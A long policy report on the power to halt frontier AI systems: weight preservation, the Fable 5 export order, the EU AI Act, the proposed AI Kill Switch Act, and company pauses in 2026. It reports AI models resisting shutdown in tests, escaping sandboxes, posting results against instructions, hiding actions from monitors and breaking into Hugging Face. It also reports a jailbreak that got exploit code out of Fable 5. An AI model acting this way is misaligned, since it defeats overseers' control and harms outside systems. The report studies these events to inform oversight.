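Anthropic gave several reasons for keeping the weights of older models. Some users are attached to these models, and researchers can learn from them. In tests with invented scenarios, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced being shut down and replaced, and a model may have less reason to resist a shutdown that isn't final. The last reason was model welfare, the possibility that AI systems have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic doesn't claim to know that they do, but keeping the weights leaves open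 the chance to correct a mistake.

Someone who doesn't believe in model welfare can still accept the promise, because storing weights is cheap. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Keeping a model running for customers costs far more, which is why Anthropic promised only to store its old models. The serious expense in storing them is keeping the weights secure.

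Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights has an exception for extreme cases. The document that sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have gives a legal requirement as an example, so a court or government might force the company to delete a model. A model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to keep might be another extreme case, but the company hasn't explained who would decide this or how. The promise is least certain if the company fails. Anthropic says it would try to preserve the weights even then, but creditors might want to sell them.

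Such a promise would probably not protect the model in the invented case, which is six weeks into training, unreleased, and not yet in significant use by the company. Yet deletion is most tempting at this stage, because few people depend on the model and the danger is new.

None of the six companies' published frameworks appears to specify who may order the deletion of a frontier system. The chief executive could presumably order one under his general authority, and at OpenAI the safety committee might claim a right to approve it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions approval by several people among its controls on access to unreleased weights. These controls are meant to prevent theft. They may also make it harder for one person to destroy the weights, but a control on copying a file doesn't necessarily stop someone from erasing it.

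Companies may have left out a rule for deleting a model's weights because they find it hard to imagine wanting to destroy something so expensive. Such a rule would be easy to write. It could let one person lock the weights away immediately, but require several people, including at least one from outside the company, to agree before anyone erased the last copy. Without such a rule, if the head of safety deleted the weights, the company would have to work out afterward whether she had exceeded her authority.

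## What governments can order

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two models the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Fable 5, the one it had offered to the general public, stayed off for about 18 days. This is the clearest case so far of a government taking a frontier system away from its users. The department relied on export law because the United States had no law written for stopping a dangerous model. The European Union has such a law, and some members of Congress want one.

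### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners to help them defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

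Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. It arrived at 5:21 pm without any details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

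The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of the hours before the order. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused", according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that recalling models for such weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

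Lutnick lifted the order in stages. On 26 June he let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* quotes his letter, in which he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". The company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and more help testing them. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

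If Anthropic's account is right, this was a false stop that achieved very little. Every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including older and weaker ones and models from other developers. An attacker who lost Fable 5 could therefore have done the same harm with another model, and stopping one company is pointless in that situation. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extremely strong.

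Officials can fairly reply that they didn't know this on the first evening, and that taking a new model offline for a while was a sensible way to find out. That is a better justification for the first few days than for the two weeks that followed.

### Whether using a model is exporting it

The department gave two legal grounds for the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation also lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The order, however, covered foreigners from every country.

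Both grounds also hold only if letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the weights or source code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

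The department's best argument is probably that foreign rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules don't treat showing the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department lifted the order a week later, so its legality may remain unsettled until the department issues another.

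Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that some people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. The designation doesn't prove that the government held a grudge, since somebody had reported a weakness in Anthropic's model. But when officials send a private letter to one company and don't explain it, outsiders can't tell whether the goal is safety or punishment.

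Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments under a law that set out a fair and transparent process "grounded in technical facts". It is easy for a company to support a law that doesn't exist yet, but it is reasonable to distinguish between the power and the process for using it. Under a sound process, officials would have told Anthropic what it was supposed to fix.

The order also addressed who could use the models, not what the models might do on their own. It would have worked badly in the invented case, because if the engineer on duty were Canadian, the order could have made it illegal for him to work with the model while the training run continued.

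### Powers in force and powers proposed

Most other measures that people call government control of AI don't let an official halt anything. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Can an official halt a model? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | In force, but their reach over AI models is disputed; lifted for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June 2026 | In effect, by barring foreign users |
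| EU AI Act | Commission able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Yes, on the EU market |
| California's frontier AI law | In force since 1 January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | On the books by September 2026 | Apparently not |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | No |
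| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed; in a House committee on 26 November 2026 | Yes, after certain incidents |

The EU's AI Act has the most developed procedure. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and it puts extra duties on those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can take several steps:

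1. It can ask the company for documents and information.
2. If these aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation.
3. It can discuss the problem with the company and make any safety promises the company offers legally binding.
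4. It can require the company to obey the rules, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act calls the last of these a request, but a company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

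This is much closer to what Anthropic asked for in June than what it got. The Commission could skip the optional discussion to move faster in an emergency, but properly evaluating a frontier system would probably take weeks. The powers were only four months old in early December, so there is little experience to judge them by. They would also be of little use on the Friday night, because the Act mostly excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission can close only the EU market, so a company that withdrew a model there could keep selling it elsewhere.

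American states have mostly required disclosure. California makes large frontier developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models before releasing them, and protect employees who raise concerns. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An earlier California bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

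New York's law requires similar plans and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an oversight office inside the department that supervises the state's banks, but the office can't close a company the way a bank supervisor can close a bank. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the changes the governor later negotiated removed that ban.

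Illinois also has a frontier safety law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's office lists it with California's and New York's among the laws that a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace. The bill would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification. These duties could help an official discover that a model is dangerous. The official would then have to persuade the company to stop the model, or ask a judge to order the company to stop it under a more general law, as California's attorney general has done in his suit against OpenAI.

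The White House Accord gives officials even less power. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Auditors may well find problems that managers have missed, but a company could break its promise by ignoring them without breaking the law.

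Governments can also get their way without giving an order. On the day that Lutnick partly eased the controls on Mythos 5, another developer said it would initially release new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Mayer Brown notes that the developer called this a short-term step. Refusing would have been risky after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

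### The text of the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would require large developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects government networks and essential services. U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

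The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. To be covered, the system must also belong to a company that operates it, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary would have to update these definitions every year, so the coverage could grow or shrink without a new law.

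The bill's current definitions leave some odd gaps. A new company with a very dangerous model but no revenue could fall outside the bill, and so might a company that only publishes weights.

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something that its developer or operator did not intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
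- it hides an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms for monitoring it or shutting it down;
- it escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last definition includes examples, such as a system changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission, but its wording is very broad. An agent that books the wrong flight because it misunderstood its instructions is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The broad wording lets the Secretary act before anybody dies, which is the purpose of a power to stop a system, but it also means she could probably find a covered incident at any large AI company if she wanted to.

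Under the bill, an emergency order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The Secretary must consider a graduated set of measures, starting with slowing the system down, limiting who can use it or reducing its computing power. Companies might also have to disable a particular ability, suspend the system, shut it down, or move services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, since a hospital or a power company may rely on the model.

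She would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first, but wouldn't need their agreement. The company would carry out the order itself. As Anadolu points out, the bill would not give the government access to developers' servers or a switch of its own.

After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as it could, and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials would then check. The duty to keep the weights is one of the best features of the bill, because it makes even a full shutdown reversible and saves the evidence. However, the duty begins only with the order, so nothing in the bill would stop a frightened or embarrassed company from deleting the model during the 15 days it has to report an incident.

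A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and she would have five days to answer. If she didn't answer, its request would be denied. Asking her to reconsider would not suspend the order. This is sensible if the model is dangerous, because otherwise a company could delay the stop just by objecting, but it is expensive for the company if the model is safe. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

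Breaking the bill's ordinary rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could defy an order and pay the maximum fine with about a seventh of its revenue. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, and managers would find it much harder to ignore a judge.

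### Arguments about the bill

Lieu argues that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, and that they can go rogue or resist people who try to intervene. He wants the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut them down. Moran says that AI should keep advancing, but that people must stay able to control it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, told Roll Call that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

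Steinhauser's point may be the strongest. Even someone who distrusts the Department of Homeland Security can want every developer to have a working off switch and to have tested it. Congress could pass that half of the bill on its own.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says he thinks officials are very unlikely to be able to stop a cyberattack with a law like this, and more likely to misuse it. He considers a government kill switch for any communications technology extremely dangerous if somebody abuses it, and sees First Amendment problems. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of similar fears about speech.

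The Fable 5 case makes the worry about misuse more credible, because it shows that officials will stretch a power they already have. But it is also an argument for the bill. Officials can already send a private letter under an export law, while under the bill they would have to identify an incident, act in proportion and report to Congress, and the company would have a clear route to court. The bill would not repeal the export controls, though, so a Secretary of Commerce who found its conditions inconvenient could still use the controls instead.

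Thierer also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the government requires when they might have competed to be safer. This can happen with any minimum standard. It would be a serious drawback if companies were competing hard on their ability to shut models down, but there is little sign that they are. His last objection is that American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. That matters more for a long halt than for an order to suspend one model after an incident, which would give the company's foreign rivals a gain of a few weeks.

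The bill also might not cover the event that prompted it. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems offered to outsiders, and that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released.

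Both points can be disputed. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have reached another company's servers have left that environment. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also already been released. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would have good reason to argue that the test was still going on.

Some exclusion for tests is necessary because developers test models by tempting them to misbehave. If every time they succeeded counted as an incident, companies would have a reason to test less. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) handles this more carefully than the Kill Switch Act. Its critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. It lists loss of control separately, without that exception. The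 Kill Switch Act could similarly exclude a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

The run in the invented case would probably still fall outside the bill's definitions, however dangerous the files turned out to be, because the company has not offered the new model to anybody.

### Progress by December 2026

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. He had gained some influence when House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, but only about five weeks remained. Eleven other AI bills had cleared a different House committee in July, and Saxena found in mid-September that none had reached the floor. If Congress doesn't pass the bill in time, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

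The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Moran will help chair a new cross-party House group on AI safety, and that an association of business leaders has asked for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. But Trump will still be president, and he has resisted anything that might slow the industry. On 4 December AP found no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final law. The proposals included a kill switch, federal safety standards, independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting.

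### What a government adds

A government can bind a company's rivals, which no board or head of safety can do. This could remove the reason companies give for not pausing alone. However, the order against Anthropic applied to one company, and an order under the Kill Switch Act would apply only to the company that had the incident, so competitors would be free to continue in both cases. Only a general rule, such as the waiting period Amodei has proposed, would restrict all of them at once.

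Officials also have a better claim than executives to decide for other people, because they answer to politicians whom voters can remove. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, so many of them might welcome a stop. But most people in the world can't vote in American elections. When the Commerce Department removed Fable 5, it decided for users in every country, in a letter they couldn't read until Bloomberg published it four days later.

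A government can stop an AI system quickly, as the department showed when it got Fable 5 switched off in a single evening. The delay comes mostly from finding out that something is wrong. The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident, about six times as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted. The official in the invented case can't be the first person to stop the run because she has never heard of it, but she might be the one who keeps it stopped when the chief executive wants to restart it on Monday.

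Governments have less expertise than the companies, but the gap is easy to overstate. The department that ordered the suspension employs some of the government's best testers of AI models, and Anthropic says the government helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. But the order showed no connection between what those testers knew and what the Secretary decided. Requiring every order to include a written technical reason, even a confidential one, would help the company fix any fault and help a judge determine whether one existed.

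Political misuse is harder to prevent, because the people who hold the power are the ones who could misuse it. The Kill Switch Act relies on reports to Congress and on the courts, but its orders have no expiry date, so a suspension could last until the Secretary chose to end it. It would be safer if each order lapsed after two weeks unless a judge renewed it. Under that rule, the department would have had to justify the suspension of Fable 5 to a court by 26 June or let people use the model again.

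## What happened when companies had to stop or hold back a system

The order against Fable 5 was unusual because in the other known cases of 2026, companies stopped or held back their own systems. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models several times, and Anthropic and Meta also delayed models. Nearly everything the public knows about those decisions comes from the companies. In an older case, an oversight body acted against management and failed. OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023 when it fired the chief executive, but he was reinstated within five days.

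### The OpenAI board and Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who resigned the same day. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the business, so it didn't need approval from investors or anyone else. The board gave almost no explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

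Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision just before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it three days after voting for the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

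The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. Losing the staff wouldn't have stopped the work either, because Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and they could have continued it there. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had told almost nobody in advance because it expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine it. The secrecy may have been necessary, but it meant employees heard about the dismissal before anyone had given them a reason to support it.

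The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and, according to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, found that it resulted from a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was at least part of the background. But the board was not trying to stop a dangerous model. A board that halted one training run and showed the staff its evidence would be asking much less of them than to accept the loss of a popular chief executive. Even so, a director considering overruling management has good reason to remember what happened to these four.

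### A model that wouldn't give up

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model could work alone for very long periods, and some OpenAI staff were using it under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which staff told the model to report its results only on an internal channel. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post results on an outside website. After about an hour the model got past its sandbox restrictions and posted its results there.

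After several incidents of this kind, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that can interrupt a session. The user then decides whether to continue. That is probably good enough for minor alarms, although the user also wants the work finished. OpenAI restored limited access after testing the new safeguards. It hasn't said who ordered the pause, when it began or what the company lost by pausing.

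OpenAI could easily reverse the pause, but it couldn't take back what the model had posted. Although staff quickly closed the post, other people working on the same problem and a model made by Anthropic had already used the idea in record-setting entries. The leaked idea was harmless in this case.

OpenAI published its account on 20 July, reporting no serious circumvention of the safeguards since the model's return several weeks earlier. That day, its security staff were discovering that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The statement was about one model and may have been accurate, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it at the time to judge how well OpenAI controlled its agents.

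### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face in July and also got into several other services. OpenAI's later reports show that its staff had several chances to stop and decided at least twice to continue, although Rosenbacke and colleagues make the company's response sound like one long failure to notice.

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through a system that was not meant for that purpose. It also saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to.
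- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to agents using the same message board. They decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the system and caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It repaired the system, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July the agents had built a new board.
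- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation runs. It connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

The attack on Hugging Face peaked from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI learned of it about a week later, nearly eight weeks after its staff had first seen the behaviour that led to it.

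According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. They saw a damaged piece of software and repaired it. As at NASA before the Challenger launch, the people making the decision didn't have information that their colleagues had. Missing information is a weaker explanation for the decision of 27 June, because the staff on call had traced the alert to the agents. Unlike the engineer in the invented case, they apparently had the authority to stop the evaluation, but they didn't see a reason to use it.

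This decision probably looks worse in hindsight than it was, since agents often misbehave in tests. But a pause on 27 June would have delayed the work by perhaps a few days, and it might have led somebody to ask the team that had seen the same thing in May.

Some of the harm was permanent, because a company can replace a stolen password but can't restore the secrecy of a file someone has read. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied private code. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million.

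OpenAI did not delete the internal model that had led the attack but quarantined its weights.

OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 transcripts to work with and published a 91-page report, so this was a serious review. But it did not cover the May observations, the decision of 27 June or the first response to the outage, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those events.

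### The August pause

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then cleared each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI's staff concluded that they couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. The next day, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

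OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. The first customers got the model two days later.

This was OpenAI's first known pause in training. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls it the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, but the company had already paused internal use of the long-running model.

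The most useful result was probably the default in the 30-minute check on alerts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show in that time that one of the most serious alerts is false. This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June. The staff on call that day had found a real cause for the alert, so under the new rule they would have been expected to pause if the system had ranked the alert as serious enough.

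OpenAI's posts use "we" throughout and don't name who ordered the August pause or mention the board's Safety and Security Committee. The company cites "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives few figures. It does say that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that customers won't be charged for this, although OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

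Toner, by then a former director, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet a safety standard, and that a fixed delay may not match the time needed. The hold on the largest run fits her description better than the two-week pause does.

### Anthropic and Meta in late summer

Anthropic said in August that it did not need to follow OpenAI. Citing a 186-page risk report, it argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said those safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a pause.

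Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 records of past evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure in July, and had found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems. In a post on 31 August, it said that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Both statements could be true, because pausing some environments is a smaller step than pausing a model, but whether a company can say it has paused depends heavily on what it chooses to call a pause.

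Halting the outside evaluations also had a drawback. It makes sense to stop a test that isn't properly sealed off until it's fixed, but in the meantime fewer outsiders are checking what the model can do.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had broken into another company during a test conducted by the security firm Irregular. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but the company gave few details. He was suggesting at the time that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so he had some reason to present the delay as proof that companies could manage by themselves.

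### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. This time the company's monitoring caught it, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It responded far more quickly than in the summer, which is evidence that the new monitoring helped.

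OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI says it fixed these before training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a much weaker claim than that no route exists, so OpenAI was sensible to cut the models off from the internet as well.

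The pause lasted 11 days, but OpenAI didn't announce that it was over until 23 October, about three weeks after training had resumed. A rival that had agreed to wait for as long as OpenAI did could not have relied on OpenAI's public statements to know when the pause ended.

A day before that announcement, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had still not verified this three weeks after training restarted.

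OpenAI later built a central system for stopping research jobs. If that system fails, or an attacker disables it, the models can't run until it is working again. A fault therefore stops jobs unnecessarily, but that is better than having a swarm of agents that nobody can switch off.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to offer the public in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them accurately what it had done. She said a model that is less inclined to give up on a difficult task may also be more inclined to overstep. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* adds that the new model was less lazy than earlier ones.

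OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout is the clearest case of a company giving up a planned product because of a safety test. It is also one of the easiest to reverse, since OpenAI can retrain the model or release it later. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said that OpenAI had released too little information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

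### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The company had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public and had held back full internal use of one model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

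Anthropic's pause, unlike most of OpenAI's, came with a plan for using the time. The company was moving more than 100 people, including some senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. It was also setting up computers that would make the weights harder to steal. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that staff had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the vulnerabilities were.

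Anthropic had gone public eleven days before. Its shares rose about 7% when trading opened that morning, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and closed up 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who decided | Part played by an oversight body | Cost made public | Could the company undo it? | What happened next |
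|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismisses Altman, November 2023 | Four of six directors | The board itself acted | Nearly all the staff threatened to leave | Yes | Altman returned within five days; three of the four directors left |
| OpenAI pauses internal use of a long-running model, by mid-2026 | Not disclosed | None disclosed | None | Yes | Limited access resumed with new monitoring |
| OpenAI continues despite warnings, May to July 2026 | Staff on call on 27 June; otherwise not disclosed | None at the time; outside review afterwards | $4 million to $15 million in computing, by outside estimates | Only partly | Agents broke into Hugging Face; OpenAI quarantined the main model |
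| OpenAI pauses some training, July to August 2026 | Not disclosed | None disclosed | Two weeks or more of training; 20% more computing for monitored work | Yes | Largest run restarted on 28 August; Astra came out in September |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and some training, by August 2026 | Not disclosed | None disclosed | Several weeks | Yes | Anthropic went on releasing models in the autumn |
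| Meta delays a Muse model, by September 2026 | Not disclosed | None disclosed | None | Yes | Zuckerberg suggested that no general slowdown was needed |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use, September 2026 | Not disclosed | None disclosed | 11 days | Yes | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not disclosed; the head of safety gave the reasons | None disclosed | A planned October release | Yes | Scientists called for independent oversight |
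| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | Not disclosed; the chief executive announced it | None disclosed | At least six weeks | Yes | Shares rose; the company will review the delay in January |

### Whether anyone overruled management

There is no public evidence that a board committee, a trust or an outside evaluator overruled management in any of the 2026 cases. The board's action in 2023 is the only clear example of an oversight body defying a chief executive, and that dispute was about whether the directors could trust him.

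The closest cases since then are at OpenAI, where the safety committee twice requested a delay, according to Zico Kolter's testimony. Management didn't resist, so the requests don't show what would have happened if it had. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, and Amodei announced the delay within weeks. The report may have influenced him, though he didn't present the delay as a response to it.

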